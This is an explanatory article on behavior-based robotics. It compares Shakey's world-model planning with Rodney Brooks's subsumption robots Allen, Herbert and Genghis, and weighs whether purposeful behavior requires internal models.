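# Behavior-based robotics and purposeful behavior without internal world models

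## World models, planners and reactive machines

In behavior-based robotics, a robot runs many simple control units side by side, each linking sensing to action for one activity, such as avoiding obstacles or following a wall. No central program keeps a description of the surroundings or draws up plans. Rodney Brooks and his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the approach from 1985 on, with robots that explored rooms, walked over rough ground and collected soda cans.

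Anyone watching such a robot would naturally describe its behavior by the end it served, such as looking for cans or getting out of the way. Behavior that invites this kind of description is purposeful, whatever produces it and whether or not it is directed at a goal in some stricter sense. The MIT robots became a test case in arguments about minds because they behaved purposefully with very little inside them that resembled a purpose or knowledge of the world. They were also a reaction against an older way of building robots, of which Shakey is the best-known example.

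### How Shakey worked

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) worked on the robot Shakey from 1966 to 1972. Shakey was a rack of electronics on wheels, with a television camera and a range-finder on top and touch sensors, called "cat whiskers", around its edge. It had no arm, so it moved things by pushing them. Most of the computing ran on a large computer connected to the robot by radio. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the project's technical reports on the second, more capable version, which the team completed in 1971.

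Shakey's software centered on a list of statements in predicate calculus, a formal language of logic. One statement gave the robot's coordinates, and others recorded facts such as that a door joined two rooms or that a box could be pushed. Every routine read from the list and wrote to it. In the main experiments, it started with 170 statements. Whenever the robot moved, the software updated the coordinates and raised its estimate of their error. Once that estimate passed a set tolerance, Shakey photographed a known landmark, such as a doorjamb, and used the picture to correct the coordinates.

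A person typed a task as an English sentence, and a program translated it into a logical formula that the robot had to make true. Another program, STRIPS, then looked for actions that would do so. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, describe this as a search through a space of world models. STRIPS had a description of each action that gave the conditions the action needed, the statements it would make false and the statements it would make true. Applying this description to the current world model, which was a list of statements, produced a new list that described the world as it would be after the action.

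Nilsson's collection works through a small example in which a robot is in room 1, a box is in room 2, a door joins the rooms, and the goal is to have a box in room 1.

- STRIPS tries to prove the goal from the current list and fails.
- It finds an action, pushing the box through the door, that would supply the missing statement. But the robot can only do this from room 2.
- "The robot is in room 2" therefore becomes a new goal, and going through the door would achieve it. The conditions for going through the door already hold.
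- STRIPS deletes "the robot is in room 1" from its copy of the list and adds "the robot is in room 2". On this altered list the conditions for pushing the box hold too.

The result is a two-step plan, and the robot has not moved yet. Where several actions could supply a missing statement, STRIPS explored them as branches of a tree. This is planning in the full sense, which means choosing an action by comparing the predicted results of alternatives before acting.

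A program called PLANEX carried out the plan. After each action, it searched for the step nearest the goal whose requirements currently held, so it could repeat a step that had failed or skip one that luck had made unnecessary. In an experiment that the team scripted and later filmed, Shakey had to block a doorway with a box, and the experimenters put an extra box in its path, in a room whose contents the list marked as unknown. The camera routine detected the obstruction and added a new box to the list. PLANEX then found that the same general plan would still work through a different room and door. If no version of the plan had worked, PLANEX would have returned the problem to STRIPS.

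### What this cost

SRI had to arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. Shakey operated in half a dozen rooms containing large boxes and wedges with flat faces. The team first painted some faces black for contrast, then switched to red because black reflected too little light for the range-finder. Dark baseboards helped the camera detect where the walls began. Regular overhead lighting removed most shadows, and the team picked floor tiles without visible markings. Even so, the routine that checked for a clear path raised false alarms because it picked up the texture of the tiles at steep camera angles.

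Shakey was also slow. Moravec (1998), in the picture caption *Shakey the robot* from his book on robots, says that even on a very good day it took hours to make and carry out a plan. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, calls Shakey and two similar robots "excruciatingly" slow, and says that most of the computing went into perception and building the model, and relatively little into planning and acting. He adds that almost nothing in the robots' surroundings moved. An experimenter might secretly shift one of Shakey's blocks, but usually only once in a run of many hours.

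Brooks was arguing for a rival approach, but Shakey's admirers remember the robot the same way. In *Shakey* (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017), the written version of a panel held in the robot's honor, Edward Feigenbaum recalls it "slowly and laboriously" computing its models and guesses that it traveled less than a kilometer in its whole working life.

It is less clear how much of this to blame on world models. The project's first computer had less main memory than the fast cache of a typical 2017 laptop, so some of the slowness came from the hardware of the period. But a faster machine would not have fixed the false alarms, which Nilsson's collection attributes to simple visual tests that could not handle the variety in the camera's images. The collection says that only a more thorough analysis of the scene, the part that takes a lot of computation, is likely to help with some of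 them.

Brooks calls the general pattern sense-model-plan-act. In an earlier paper, *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986), he objects to it as much for engineering reasons as for its speed. If sensing feeds a map, the map feeds a planner and the planner feeds the motors, a builder needs some version of every piece before the robot can run, and changing one piece can force changes in its neighbors. His alternative, the subsumption architecture, stacks layers that each form a complete path from sensing to action.

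### What counts as a model

Some of the later disagreements are partly about words, so the words need fixing.

Internal state is anything a controller carries from one moment to the next, such as a single bit, a timer or a full map. A representation is internal state that stands for something in the world and that the system uses for that reason. Reasonable people disagree about what qualifies. If a robot uses a timer to back away for two seconds after a bump, for example, some would say the timer stands for the obstacle and others would not.

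A world model here mainly means an internal structure that a system can use to work out what would happen if it acted in a given way. Usage varies a lot, and Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, considers the term still ambiguous. Zhu defines it as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics in support of understanding, prediction or decisions. Taken literally, that definition excludes Shakey's starting list, because the experimenters supplied it by hand, and includes a learned floor plan that makes no predictions.

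A reactive controller acts on current sensor readings and at most a little internal state. There are intermediate cases between such controllers and Shakey, although the contrast seems stark.

### Four robots and a door

A robot might have to reach a doorway across a room. A low box is in the way, but the robot's camera can see over it.

The simplest robot has no internal state. If a whisker touches something, it turns left; if the camera shows the doorway, it steers toward it; otherwise it drives forward. These rules are enough to get it to the doorway in an empty room. If a box is in the way, the robot touches it and turns left until the whisker is free, but then the camera shows the doorway again and the robot steers back into the box. The same readings always produce the same action, so it can repeat this until its battery runs out. Shakey's lowest-level reflexes worked this way. For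 instance, its motors stopped for as long as a whisker touched something.

With a timer added, the robot ignores the doorway for ten seconds after a bump and follows whatever surface it has hit. That will usually get it around a box, but not around a long partition. The robot still doesn't keep track of where it is, but its past now affects what it does. It is a reactive controller with or without the timer. Shakey also stored small pieces of state like the timer. One bit in its touch record showed that it had hit something immovable and backed away, even though nothing was touching it any longer. Its routines also counted how often they had tried each action, and stopped when repeating it wasn't working.

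A robot with a map stores the doorway's position and its own, so it can head for a doorway it cannot currently see, even one in another room. Shakey's routine for moving to an adjoining room looks reactive when written out, because it is a short table of conditions and actions. If the robot is in front of the door and the door is open, it drives through. If it is only near an open door, it lines up. If it is near the door and the door's status is unknown, it takes a picture. If the door is closed, it gives up. In all other cases, it travels to a point near the door. The program runs down the table, performs the first action whose condition holds, and then checks again.

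However, the conditions in the table refer to the stored list and not to the sensors. If somebody closes the door unnoticed, the robot carries on as if it were open until a bump or a picture corrects the list. Nilsson, looking back in Kuipers and colleagues, describes these tables as reactive to the current situation. That seems fair, as long as one remembers that the "situation" was the one on file. (Shakey's last rule also called up a route planner. A robot that only has a map would simply drive at the stored coordinates.)

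Suppose the box stands in the doorway. The map can only record that the way is blocked. A robot that uses a model to predict the effects of its actions can work out that pushing the box would clear the doorway, and that leaving by another door and coming around would also get it to the other side. It can then choose between these options before acting. To do this, it needs a description of what each of its actions does, and its predictions are only as accurate as those descriptions.

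Having a map is close to having a world model. A map and a rule for how rolling forward changes the robot's coordinates are enough to predict where a given movement would end. Whether the system has a world model then depends on whether anything in it can make that prediction. An outside observer may not be able to tell, because all four robots drive to the door in an empty room.

### Tortoises and an ant

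Observers can read more into a machine than its builder put there, a point that was already old when Brooks used it. Around 1950, Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, England, built small wheeled robots that he called tortoises. Each had a light sensor, a touch contact and a circuit with two vacuum tubes. A tortoise steered toward moderate light, turned away from very bright light and went around obstacles it bumped into. Walter put a bright lamp in a hutch with a battery charger. A tortoise with a full battery turned away from the lamp. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, so the tortoise responded to the lamp as it would to moderate light and drove into the hutch. To a visitor, this looked like an animal going home to feed. Nothing in the circuit represented food or home, except, arguably, the falling voltage.

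Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, gave the best-known version of this idea in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). An ant's path across a beach winds so much that it would be hard to describe, yet the ant may just be heading roughly for home and turning aside when something is in the way. Most of the path's complexity comes from the beach. Simon was not opposed to planning, having helped to write the General Problem Solver, the program from which STRIPS took its strategy of working back from the goal. The first of the nine principles in Brooks's 1986 paper is that complex behavior may just reflect a complex environment, and that the complexity may be something an observer ascribes to the creature.

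The ant example shows only that we can't infer complicated machinery from a complicated path. It doesn't show that the machinery is simple, still less that it contains no model. Simon himself granted that the ant has a general sense of where home lies, which is internal state and arguably a representation.

How much modeling does purposeful behavior require? If a machine is given more and more reactive parts, does it eventually become able to plan, even though none of the parts can?

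Brooks argues that purposeful behavior needs no central model, and that complete internal models of the world are both impossible to obtain and unnecessary for acting competently. Some critics reply that his robots did contain models, in pieces small and scattered enough to overlook. Others hold that only some tasks are impossible without a model, and that the useful work is finding out which.

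## How the subsumption architecture controls a robot

Allen, the first subsumption robot Brooks built, is the easiest to examine because he published its modules and the wires between them. It was about 17 inches across and 30 inches high, with two television cameras, wheels that all steered together and a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which measure distance by timing the echo of a pulse of sound. Most of the computing ran off the robot on a Lisp machine, a workstation designed for the programming language Lisp. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* describes a radio link between the robot and the workstation, whereas *MIT Mobile Robots* (Flynn and Brooks, 1987) describes a cable.

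### Slicing by activity

Brooks divided his controller by activity rather than by the functions in the sense-model-plan-act pattern. One piece handled avoiding things, another handled wandering, and each did whatever sensing and motor control its activity needed.

He had the idea before he had a working robot. Brooks (1985), in *A Mobile Robot Project*, compares ordinary robot controllers to diamonds, which a single flaw ruins, and animal brains to balls of mud. Evolution keeps adding lumps to the ball, and if one lump fails, the rest is still a perfectly good ball of mud, only smaller. (He took the comparison from Joel Moses, who had used it for programming languages, and he admitted that his knowledge of evolution came from magazines and popular books.)

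By 1986 he had a list of eight "levels of competence", each a class of things the robot should be able to do:

- Level 0: avoid touching anything, whether or not it moves.
- Level 1: wander around without hitting things.
- Level 2: explore, by picking out distant places that look reachable and going to them.
- Level 3: make a map and use it to plan routes.
- Level 4: detect changes in the parts of the surroundings that normally stay the same.
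- Level 5: reason about identifiable objects and do tasks that involve them.
- Level 6: make and carry out plans to change the world in some desired way.
- Level 7: reason about how objects behave, and adjust plans to suit.

Each level includes the ones before it. Brooks built a complete controller for level 0, debugged it and didn't change it again. For level 1, he added a second layer that could read signals inside the first and replace some of them. He had a working robot as soon as the first layer was finished, and he could test each new layer on it.

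Allen never got past level 2. Flynn and Brooks explain that the modules turned out to be so simple that the team paused before adding more layers and built the same kind of controller directly in hardware on other robots. The can-collecting Herbert was one of these, and the six-legged Genghis later used the same architecture.

The upper half of the list is full of maps, plans and reasoning, although Brooks is known for rejecting them. Two of the nine principles in the 1986 paper are that map making is crucial and that the robot must model the world in three dimensions. Much of the 1985 plan was about maps that could tolerate measurement errors. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, points out that Brooks at first presented subsumption as compatible with the traditional design, because he accepted that a builder might have to divide a single layer by function in the old way. But Gat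 adds that the layers Brooks actually built look nothing like that. They are small networks of very simple machines.

### Modules and wires

Each module is a finite state machine, which is always in one of a few named states and moves between them by fixed rules. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, calls it an augmented finite state machine because it also has timers and registers, which hold data. No module on Allen needed more than eight states.

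A state does one of four things. It sends a message, stores a newly computed value, tests a condition to choose between two next states, or waits for certain messages to arrive or a certain time to pass. Avoid, the module that steers Allen around obstacles, uses all four:

1. It waits until a new force and a new heading have both arrived. The force sums up the obstacles nearby, and the heading is the direction another module wants to go.
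2. It adds the two together and stores the result.
3. It tests whether the result is large enough to matter. If not, it goes back to waiting.
4. If so, it converts the result into a motor command, sends the command and goes back to waiting.

The stored result lasts only until the next round overwrites it.

Modules have no shared memory and communicate only by sending messages along wires. Each input holds one message, and a new message replaces it whether or not the module has read it. The sender gets no acknowledgement. Brooks reports that messages are lost quite often. This is tolerable because most of Allen's messages soon go out of date, and if a module misses one sonar map, another arrives shortly. Losing messages would be a serious problem in a design that sent important messages only once.

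Layers interact through two kinds of connection, called inhibition and suppression. In inhibition, an extra wire ends at a module's output, and a message on that wire blocks the output for a set time. In suppression, the wire ends at a module's input. A message on it blocks the usual input for a set time and enters the module instead, and the module processes it like any other message.

A higher layer never has to hand back control, because its blocking of the lower layer's messages ends after a time limit. If the higher layer crashes, falls behind or has nothing to send, the lower layer's messages soon get through again. In the plan of February 1985, Brooks had wanted each layer to recognize when it could not cope and give up control, but the time limits make this self-assessment unnecessary.

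Setting the time limits was awkward, though. In the 1986 paper's main example, Avoid suppresses commands to the module that turns the robot, with a time constant of 20.0 and no unit. An earlier version of the system, which Brooks described in a September 1985 memo also titled *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, has a limit of 1.5 seconds on the equivalent wire. The memo reports tests only in simulation. If the later figure is also in seconds, the escape reflex could rarely have moved the robot once it began to wander, which is hard to reconcile with Brooks's report that the reflex still acted when the wandering robot got too close to something. Brooks describes a better arrangement on later robots, in which blocking lasted only two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds on most of them, and a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control.

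### Layer 0: getting out of the way

The bottom layer has six modules.

- Sonar discards invalid readings and turns the rest into a map that gives the direction and distance of obstacles from the robot. In the 1985 code it does this once a second.
- Collide checks the map for anything dead ahead and, if it finds something, sends a halt signal to Forward. It does this even when the robot is standing still, in which case the signal has no effect.
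- Feelforce treats every obstacle on the map as pushing the robot away, and adds the pushes into one force.
- Runaway compares that force with a threshold. If the force is larger, Runaway sends Turn a command to move the way the force points.
- Turn rotates the robot on the spot and passes the command on to Forward. It then ignores new commands until Forward has finished.
- Forward drives the robot ahead and stops early if a halt signal arrives. Once the robot is still, Forward reports the readings from the wheels, and this message resets Turn.

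With only this layer running, Allen found a large empty space and stayed there until something came near, then moved away. If it was about to hit a wall on the way, Collide stopped it, and Runaway's next command took account of the wall. Allen could therefore need many short moves to get away from a person. It ran this way for several hours without hitting anything, although Brooks adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

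Two people could herd Allen nearly anywhere, including through doors and between rows of disk drives. Each person added a push, so the two could set the direction of the combined push by choosing where to stand. None of Allen's modules had any information about doors, and only the two people knew the destination, though a visitor would have seen a robot leaving the room by the door.

### Layer 1: wandering

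Layer 1 adds two modules, Wander and Avoid. Wander sends out a random heading about every ten seconds. Avoid treats this heading as a pull on the robot and adds the push from Feelforce. It then sends the resulting command to Turn along a wire that suppresses the commands from Runaway.

Runaway keeps running while it is suppressed, but its commands have no effect. The robot still avoids obstacles because Avoid has included the same push in its sum. A higher layer thus "subsumes" a lower one by using the lower layer's results to take over its job. Collide still runs independently and can halt the robot.

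To illustrate the addition with invented numbers, suppose an obstacle *d* meters away pushes the robot away with a force of 1/*d*², following the inverse-square rule of the 1986 paper, and the heading pulls it north with a force of 2. The sonar map shows one obstacle 2 meters to the north and another 1 meter to the north-east.

- The first pushes south with a force of 1/2² = 0.25.
- The second pushes south-west with a force of 1/1² = 1, which amounts to 0.71 south and 0.71 west.
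- The northward total is 2 − 0.25 − 0.71 = 1.04, and the westward total is 0.71.

Together these make a force of about 1.26, pointing about 34 degrees west of north. Avoid has a threshold of 1.0, so it sends the command and the robot veers away from the nearer obstacle. (On the real robot, the threshold screened out movements that would have taken less than a second.)

Brooks describes this as planning ahead a little, but it isn't planning in the full sense, because Avoid predicts nothing and evaluates only the direction given by the sum. The method doesn't depend on the exact force rule. The 1985 memo used the fifth power of distance instead of the square, and Brooks says a wide range of rules would work for the bottom layer.

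With both layers running, Allen no longer stayed in an open space. After a few seconds it set off in a random direction, and then in another. It tended to overshoot slightly and end up close enough to an object to trigger Runaway. Brooks had not calibrated the sonars. He suggested that a robot might use these overshoots to adjust its own settings, but he did not build this.

### Layer 2: going somewhere

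The third layer gives the robot places to go. A module called Status reports whether the robot is moving, and the other modules use this report.

1. When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, Whenlook starts a search for a new target. It inhibits Wander, so that the robot stays where it is during the search, and resets Pathplan and Integrate.
2. A corridor finder looks for a long stretch of free space. Brooks meant it to use the two cameras, but the vision software was not ready, so a sonar routine took its place. It usually picked the most distant point in the room.
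3. A module called Look filters out poor candidates and passes an acceptable one to Pathplan, as an angle to turn and a distance to travel.
4. Pathplan sends a heading to Avoid, which suppresses the random headings from Wander. Avoid adds the push from obstacles as usual, so the robot may go in a somewhat different direction.
5. Integrate adds up the movements that the wheels have reported since the search. Pathplan compares this total with the target and sends a new heading, and repeats this until the two are close enough.

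In the example, suppose the target is 4 meters north and the robot has just driven 1 meter in the direction Avoid chose, 34 degrees west of north. That took it 0.83 meters north and 0.56 meters west. The target is now 3.17 meters north and 0.56 meters east of the robot, so the next heading is about 10 degrees east of north, with 3.2 meters to go. Pathplan receives no information about the obstacle and doesn't need any, since it corrects for a detour in the same way whatever its cause.

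Pathplan repeatedly points the robot straight at the target and leaves Avoid to handle the obstacles, so it doesn't plan a path despite its name. This worked well. Allen swerved when people walked in front of it but still reached its target, even if it had to squeeze between closely spaced obstacles. Its measurements of its own movement were less reliable because it couldn't detect when a wheel slipped. In simulation, Brooks added an error of up to 5 percent to every turn and forward movement, and the robot missed its targets slightly.

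### A stall and a retry

Sonar can miss a wall, for instance when the pulse glances off at an angle and returns late or not at all. Such failures sometimes led Allen to pick a target on the far side of a wall.

Suppose the target again pulls north with a force of 2 and a wall, treated as one obstacle for simplicity, blocks the robot's path. The wall pushes back with a force of only 0.25 when the robot is 2 meters away, so the robot keeps driving. At 0.8 meters, the push is 1/0.8², or about 1.56. The net force is then 0.44, which is below Avoid's threshold of 1.0, so Avoid sends no command. Runaway uses only the push, and its threshold in the 1985 code is 3.0, so it sends no command either and the robot stops. With these numbers, the robot would stall anywhere between about 0.6 meters and 1 meter from the wall.

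After a few seconds, Whenlook detects that the robot is idle and starts a new search. If the corridor finder identifies a different target, the robot turns and drives toward it.

No module in Allen registers that the way is blocked. When it is, Avoid has a sum that is too small to act on, and Whenlook has a signal that the robot is not moving. Whenlook would have the same signal if Allen had just arrived at its target, and a new search follows in both cases. Someone watching a blocked Allen would probably say that it had tried to get somewhere, found the way blocked, given up and tried somewhere else, but inside the robot, giving up is the same event as moving on after a success.

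The earlier code has no Whenlook module. Pathplan sends one heading and then waits for a report of movement, which does not come if Avoid does not act on the heading. However, each message from Pathplan suppresses Wander for only 15 seconds. After that, a random heading from Wander can reach Avoid and move the robot, and the report of this movement restarts Pathplan with the same target. Read literally, the code would make the robot drift away from the wall and then return to it, perhaps at a different angle. Brooks does not report seeing this, but an observer who did might well have called the robot persistent. Adding Whenlook, which only reacts to idleness, makes the robot seem to give up instead.

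Brooks says that "seemingly goal-directed behavior" in his robots comes from the interaction of simpler behaviors that are not goal-directed. The retry is a good example. The trip itself is a weaker one because Pathplan stores a target, measures the remaining distance and stops when that distance is small enough.

The retry also has a weakness, because Allen keeps no record of failed targets. If the same sonar error recurs, the robot can choose the same wall again, whereas a person who abandons a blocked route normally remembers that it was blocked.

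### What Allen stored

Allen carried more from moment to moment than the word "reflex" suggests, although nearly all of it was short-lived.

| What it stored | Where | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Map of obstacles around the robot | Inputs of Collide and Feelforce | About a second, until the next map |
| Sum of the pull and the pushes | Avoid | Until the next sum |
| Target heading and distance | Pathplan | Until the next target |
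| Total movement since the last search | Integrate | Until the next search |
| Whether the robot was moving | Status | Until it started or stopped |
| Which state the module was in | Every module | Until the next change of state |
| Time left on a delay or a block | Wander, Whenlook and the suppressed or inhibited wires | Seconds |

It had no record of the rooms it had been in, the walls it had passed or the targets it had already visited.

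Gat argues that stored information causes trouble when it no longer matches the world, as with Shakey and the closed door. Allen could not rely on outdated information for long, because a new sonar map replaced the old one every second. But Gat also describes how a robot can go wrong by storing too little. When a sonar pulse glances off a wall, the wall can vanish from the readings. A robot that remembered the wall from a moment ago could conclude that it was probably still there, but a purely reactive one may drive into it. Allen was open to this mistake because each new map overwrote the last.

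The movement total was the only item whose error could grow steadily, because every wheel slip added to the error. Allen had no equivalent of Shakey's landmark photographs, but Whenlook reset the total at each new search, so errors could build up only over a single trip.

Some of these items are plausibly representations. Brooks calls the repulsive forces the "internal representation" that the bottom layer used. A world model is harder to find among them. Integrate comes closest, since it has a rule for adding a movement to a position, which could in principle be used for prediction. But Integrate only ever received movements that the wheels had already made.

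## The case that purposeful behavior needs no central model

Allen kept no record of the rooms it had been in, and Brooks came to see this as an advantage. If a robot can look at a room again, it may not need a stored description of it.

### Sensing instead of remembering

Brooks sums this up by calling the world "its own best model", since it is always up to date and contains every detail there is to know. He adds that the trick is to sense it "appropriately and often enough".

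The case is strongest for things that move. A person walking at 1 meter per second is at most 1 meter from where a sensor reading placed them a second ago. If the robot spends a minute planning, the person could be 60 meters away, and a plan for getting around them is useless. The case is weaker for walls, because a map of them can stay correct for years. The slogan also applies only to what the sensors can reach. A robot that needs something in another room can't see it, so it needs some other way of getting there.

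Models also delay action. Brooks describes replacing long calculations with many short ones that run side by side, each getting from sensors to motors in a few steps. Each added layer is another short path, so the robot reacts about as fast as before. He points to brains for support. By the usual estimates, neurons compute at no more than about 1,000 steps a second, so whatever a person does within half a second can take at most about 500 steps in a row. This is a good argument against long chains of reasoning in fast actions, but a weaker one against models as such, because a brain could store a model across many neurons and consult it in parallel.

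If no module contains the goal, something else must explain why the robot's behavior serves one. Brooks attributes this to the arrangement of the modules, which determines which sensor triggers which action and which action takes priority when two conflict.

Jonathan Connell, the student who programmed Herbert, illustrated this in his 1989 thesis with a coastal snail that feeds near the waterline. It has only a few reflexes:

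- It crawls upward.
- It crawls away from light.
- If it is upside down under water, it crawls toward light instead.
- If it dries out, it stops.

Suppose the snail is climbing an underwater rock and comes to a crack. It goes in because the crack is dark, then climbs the back wall onto the ceiling, where it is upside down. Its response to light now reverses, so it leaves the crack and resumes climbing. None of its reflexes refers to cracks, dead ends or food, though an observer might say that the snail explored the crack, found a dead end and went back to looking for food. Evolution fixed the conditions under which each reflex takes over, and those conditions produce the route.

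Squirt, a 50-gram robot from Brooks's laboratory, worked similarly. One behavior drove it in a spiral until its light sensor registered darkness, and then stopped it. After a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, another behavior drove it some distance toward the source of the noise. The first behavior then took over again and found a new dark spot. The 1,300-byte control program therefore kept moving Squirt's hiding place closer to wherever things were happening.

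A set of reflexes like this serves its purpose only in the right surroundings. If the light in the crack came from the back, the same reflexes would presumably leave the snail stuck inside. Brooks can accept that, since he holds that intelligence depends on how a creature and its surroundings interact. But the designer, or evolution, has to fit the reflexes to the surroundings in advance.

### What Brooks denied and what he allowed

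Brooks rejected the representations of traditional artificial intelligence, in which a program keeps an objective description of the world, with a symbol for each object, and a general reasoner works on the symbols. He also rejected "explicit representations of goals within the machine". Critics often took him to be rejecting every kind of internal representation, a criticism he called invalid in 1991.

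His robots could carry internal state and were "not at all constrained to be purely reactive". They could also have partial models, with each layer extracting only the aspects of the world relevant to it. He thought a robot might sometimes need to build and maintain a map for more general navigation than Herbert's.

The case for partial models is stronger than the slogan that the world is its own model. In a standard puzzle of the period, a monkey has to reach some bananas by moving a box. Brooks points out that a description in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what suits that task but doesn't help in deciding whether the bananas are rotten. No single description suits every task, so a central model has to include whatever any task might require, whereas a layer that does one thing can store only the one or two quantities it uses.

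His position on goals is less clear. The 1991 paper that rejects explicit goals also describes Allen's top layer as selecting "a goal to head towards". It then says that Toto, a later robot that built a map of its surroundings, shows that such systems can have goals, make plans and form expectations. He insists only that they do so without central, manipulable or symbolic representations.

These statements are consistent if Brooks objects to the form a goal takes. Shakey's goal was a logical formula that a planner read and broke into parts. Allen's was an angle and a distance stored in the registers of one module, and no other part of the robot could reason about it. On this reading, Brooks denies that a robot needs goals of Shakey's kind but leaves open that something inside it may stand for where it is going. Many of his readers, friendly or hostile, thought he was making a broader claim.

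In *Intelligence Without Representation*, which he finished in 1987 and published in 1991, Rodney Brooks concluded that explicit representations and models of the world get in the way in very simple intelligence, so it is better to use the world itself as the model. He also proposed a broader hypothesis, which he called radical, that representation is the wrong unit of abstraction for building the bulkiest parts of intelligent systems.

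A single robot that does a task without a central model shows that the task doesn't require one. Showing that a model would have hindered the robot takes a comparison. Brooks compares Allen with the Stanford Cart, an earlier robot that built a model of its surroundings from camera images. He reports that Allen performed better on comparable tasks and used much less computation, even allowing for their different sensors. He concedes that Allen and Shakey did different classes of task, and says Shakey could not have done what Allen did. Allen could not have done Shakey's tasks either, since nothing in it could have worked out how to block a doorway with a box.

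As for the hypothesis, a handful of robots can make it more or less plausible but can't settle it.

### How Herbert collected a can

Herbert did the longest task of any of these robots. It wandered around the offices at MIT, looked for a soda can, picked it up and carried it back to where the robot had started. Connell's program had over 40 behaviors, running on 24 slow onboard processors. Thirty infrared sensors detected nearby obstacles. A laser system measured depth once a second across a 60-degree view, out to about 12 feet. The robot also had a magnetic compass and an arm with several simple sensors on its hand.

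Connell allowed Herbert no internal state lasting longer than three seconds and no messages between behaviors. Allen, by contrast, stored a target for a whole trip, and its modules used one another's signals. Each of Herbert's behaviors took input from sensors and sent commands to a shared arbitration network. If two behaviors sent conflicting commands to a motor, the network followed the one with the higher fixed priority.

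Without messages, one behavior could affect another only by changing something that the other could sense. Brooks describes how this worked when Herbert found a can:

1. The laser routine detected a shape like a soda can and drove the base until the arm was lined up with it. The base then stopped.
2. The arm behaviors were monitoring the shaft encoders, which measure how far the wheels turn. When the wheels were still, the arm started to move.
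3. The sensors on the hand located the can, and the arm moved the hand until there was a finger on either side of it.
4. The can interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers. This triggered a grasping reflex, and the hand closed.
5. Once the hand had grasped something, the arm pulled back.

The arm moved because the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed because something had broken the beam. Each stage left the robot in a physical state that set off the next, without the laser routine ever sending the arm a signal that there was a can.

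This is why Herbert would accept a can from a person. When someone put a can between its fingers, the can broke the beam, the hand closed, and the arm pulled back as usual. The first three stages had not happened, but no behavior depended on them. The same independence let the arm adapt to cluttered desks, where it could not follow a fixed sequence of movements.

According to Brooks, Herbert could take advantage of good luck and respond to changes, such as something coming toward it, because it did not have to set up expectations about what would happen next. The older robot Shakey had some of this flexibility too, since its PLANEX program could skip a step that luck had made unnecessary. But PLANEX needed a routine to detect the change and enter it in the list of statements, while Herbert got the same flexibility using one beam, without keeping a list.

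The design also has a weakness: if the second step is taken literally, the arm would start to search whenever the wheels stopped, whatever the reason. Stopped wheels are a good sign that a can is in front of the robot only if the base rarely stops for other reasons, and Connell had to arrange that.

### How Herbert got home

Herbert brought the can back without a map, using rules that combined its compass reading with whatever its sensors detected nearby, such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". It had one set of rules for the way out and another for the way back, and the distance between its fingers determined which set applied.

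Suppose Herbert starts at the west end of a corridor that runs east, with all the offices on the north side. Without a can, Herbert follows the corridor east and drives north into offices through their doors. When it leaves an office, it is heading south. If its hand is empty, it turns left (east) toward the next office. If it has a can, it turns right (west) and follows the corridor home. It can do this from any office without storing which one it was in or how far it has come.

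The can serves as Herbert's memory. After picking one up, the robot has to behave differently for minutes at a time, but it could store information for only three seconds. The can maintains the changed behavior by keeping Herbert's fingers a can's width apart. If Herbert dropped the can, its fingers would no longer be that far apart and it should go back to searching, whereas an internal record that it was holding a can would be wrong until some routine corrected it.

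But the rules work only in a building whose layout suits them. With offices on both sides of the corridor, Herbert would need more rules, and if the corridor formed a loop or branched several times, the compass and the can might not be enough to determine the right turn. Brooks says that careful design of the rules guaranteed that Herbert would retrace its path "with reasonable reliability", but whoever designed them had to know the layout.

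### How well Herbert worked

Brooks reports that, in demonstrations of parts of the task, Herbert found cans with its laser in some tens of trials, picked up cans more than 100 times and navigated reliably for many hours in total. It performed the whole sequence, from setting out to returning with a can, in "one finale".

These are counts of demonstrations without a count of failures, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. Even if each part of the behavior is reliable, the whole may not be. If finding, reaching, grasping and returning each worked nine times in ten, for example, the full sequence would succeed about two times in three.

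Brooks blames the hardware for Herbert's limited performance. The robot's chips worked loose from their sockets after an average of no more than 15 minutes. This reasonably explains the lack of longer runs, but we don't know how well the control program would have done on a sturdier robot.

One complete run is enough to show that a robot can collect a can without a central model or long-term internal state, but it is poor evidence that this approach is better. As with Walter's tortoises, an observer could easily overestimate Herbert, because it appeared to build maps and plan paths but did neither.

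### Walking without a model of the body

A robot that needs no model of the room might still need a model of itself. Walking on six legs seems to require one, because the robot falls if it lifts the wrong legs together. In the conventional solution Brooks describes, a central store holds the robot's position and orientation, a planner updates them, and the software calculates from each update what every leg should do.

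Genghis, a walking robot that weighed about a kilogram, had no such store. Its program consisted of 57 augmented finite state machines. Each leg had two motors, one to swing it forward and back and one to raise and lower it, and separate parts of the network controlled them. Brooks's 1989 paper on the robot, *A Robot that Walks*, explains how a step came about:

1. One machine sends lift signals to the legs in a repeating pattern.
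2. When a leg is up, a machine belonging to that leg swings it forward.
3. Another machine belonging to the leg lowers it again.
4. Meanwhile, a single machine adds up how far forward or back all six legs are. If the total is too far forward, it signals the legs to move back a little. The raised leg is unaffected, because the forward swing suppresses this signal.

The legs on the ground push backward, so the body moves forward. None of the machines computes where the body is or where it should go next.

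The adding machine in the fourth step is a small exception to the separation between parts, since it adds up the angles of all six legs and sends the same correction to each. But a running total of leg angles is much less than a model of the body, because it doesn't include the robot's position and can't be used to work out what would happen if a particular leg were lifted.

Further layers used force sensors to adapt to rough ground, whiskers to lift the feet over obstacles, and a tilt sensor to switch off the rough-ground adaptation when it was unhelpful. The last layers used infrared sensors that respond to body heat. One let the robot walk only when a person was present. Another adjusted how far some of the legs swung back according to the direction of the heat, so that the robot turned toward the person. To an onlooker, the robot appeared to wait for someone and then follow them.

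Brooks believes that distributed control made Genghis robust on rough ground. He gives no comparison with a centrally controlled robot of the same build, so the belief is plausible but untested.

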